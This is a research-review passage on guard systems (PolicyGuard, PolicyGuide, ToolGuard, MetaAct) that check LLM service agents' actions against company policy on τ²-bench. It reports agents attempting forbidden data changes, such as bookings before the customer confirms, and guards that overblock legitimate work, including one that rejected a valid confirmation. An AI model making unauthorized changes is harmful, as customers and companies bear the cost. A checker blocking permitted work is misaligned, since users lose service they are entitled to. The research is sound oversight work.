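In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) added a checker to the service agents in τ²-bench. Before the agent changes any data, the checker, a second language model, reads the whole conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for that kind of change. It either allows the change or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. The table shows the share of airline tasks completed correctly in all four trials, without and with the checker.

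| Agent | All tasks | Tasks requiring refusal | Tasks requiring action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% → 58% | 75% → 100% | 19% → 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 96% → 100% | 50% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 75% → 100% | 23% → 23% |

Most of the gain came from tasks in which the agent should refuse. Success on tasks that require action stayed the same or rose, so the checker was not improving results just by blocking everything.

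ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns policy rules into code, blocked too much. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score from 72% to 58%. On tasks requiring action, ToolGuard blocked 74–79% of attempted changes, depending on the agent, compared with 36–55% for PolicyGuard. Not all of these blocks were mistakes. For example, an agent may have tried to make a booking before the customer confirmed it.

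Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the airline's 43 rules depend on the conversation or on earlier look-ups. For example, a booking request is allowed only after the customer confirms, so a program given only the request can't determine whether it is allowed. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard without the checklist, the agent's success rate on tasks requiring action fell from 26% to zero.

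In these tests, the checker and the agent were both copies of GPT-5.4. The checker could recognize forbidden changes that the agent was about to make, which suggests that many of the agent's failures didn't come from an inability to judge the condition. A focused check just before the action seems to have helped. The separate checker raised the overall score by 12 points. When the researchers instead asked the agent to review its own action using the same policy and checklist, the score rose by only 4 points. The gap between the two gains is four tasks out of 50, so it is only weak evidence that the check has to be independent.

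### Keeping track of the procedure

PolicyGuard raised GPT-5.4's score by only about one point in both the shop and telecom domains. In telecom, 27 of the 50 rules require steps in a particular order, such as checking whether one fix worked before trying the next. Customers make many of the fixes on their own phones, so there may be no data change for PolicyGuard to intercept.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks the agent earlier. It uses a language model to turn the policy into a graph of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and prompts the agent to do it. GPT-5.4's score rose from 46% to 62% on airline tasks and from 19% to 61% on telecom tasks. The gain on shop tasks, from 59.6% to 61.4%, wasn't statistically significant.

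The researchers also tested the graph and the outside tracker separately. The next table shows GPT-5.4's success on tasks that require action. The shop and telecom results come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Help given to the agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 56% | 5% |
| The graph in its own prompt | 15% | 31% | 5% |
| An outside tracker with the policy text | 19% | 56% | 5% |
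| An outside tracker with the graph | 35% | 69% | 68% |

Neither the tracker nor the explicit list of steps helped on its own. The tracker with the policy text ran on the same schedule as the full system, so the extra model calls alone can't explain the gain. The agents seem to have had trouble keeping their place in the procedure, and the tracker could only help with this when it had the list of steps. The telecom figures come from only 19 tasks, but the rise from one success to 13 is too large to dismiss as luck.

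As outcomes improved, so did adherence to procedure. In a separate check of telecom runs, the share that reached the right result and followed every required step in order rose from 17.5% to 56.2%.

PolicyGuide is less strict than PolicyGuard. It succeeded on 92% of the airline tasks requiring refusal, compared with PolicyGuard's 100%, but did better than PolicyGuard on tasks requiring action. It blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again can make the change. It also made conversations take about five and a half times as long.

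### Translating the conditions correctly

Guards, checklists, graphs and planning through a formal solver all require a person or a language model to translate the conditions correctly. This moves part of the difficulty from the moment of decision to an earlier stage. That can be worthwhile because a person can inspect the translation before anyone uses it, but a mistake in the translation can affect every case.

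MetaAct produced usable guards for only 10 of 30 kinds of ScienceWorld task. Most rejected guards failed because they didn't block any action in the failed attempts they were supposed to prevent. Adding another type of rule didn't increase the number of tasks the system covered. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the hard part is turning a description of what went wrong into a rule that applies at the right moment.

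A guard can also apply too widely. When the system learned only from failed WebShop attempts, its proposed guard would have interfered with 61% of the successful attempts. The researchers now test each guard on records of both failed and successful attempts before using it. This catches many such errors, but it requires having records of success. Sampling several candidate actions and keeping one that passes a program's check has the same weakness, because the program may contain the wrong condition.

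PolicyGuard's checklist was fairly accurate. It stated 34 of the airline's 43 rules exactly, covered eight partially and missed one. It also gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. The checker reads the original policy too, which limits the effect of these errors, but it can still apply a condition too literally. In one case it rejected "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the customer hadn't answered with just the word "yes".

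Training removes the need to translate each new instruction by hand, but Yamin and colleagues had to know the correct formula to produce the training answers. Their models still struggled to recognize the formula in unfamiliar wording. DecisionFlow has the model make a new translation for every case, so a mistake affects only one decision, but nobody is likely to check the translation before the model uses it.

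When a policy is ambiguous, even a careful translator can't tell from the text which meaning was intended. A programmer writing a guard for the airline's unclear rule on upgrading basic economy tickets has to choose one reading. The guard will then enforce that reading on every passenger, even if the airline meant the other.
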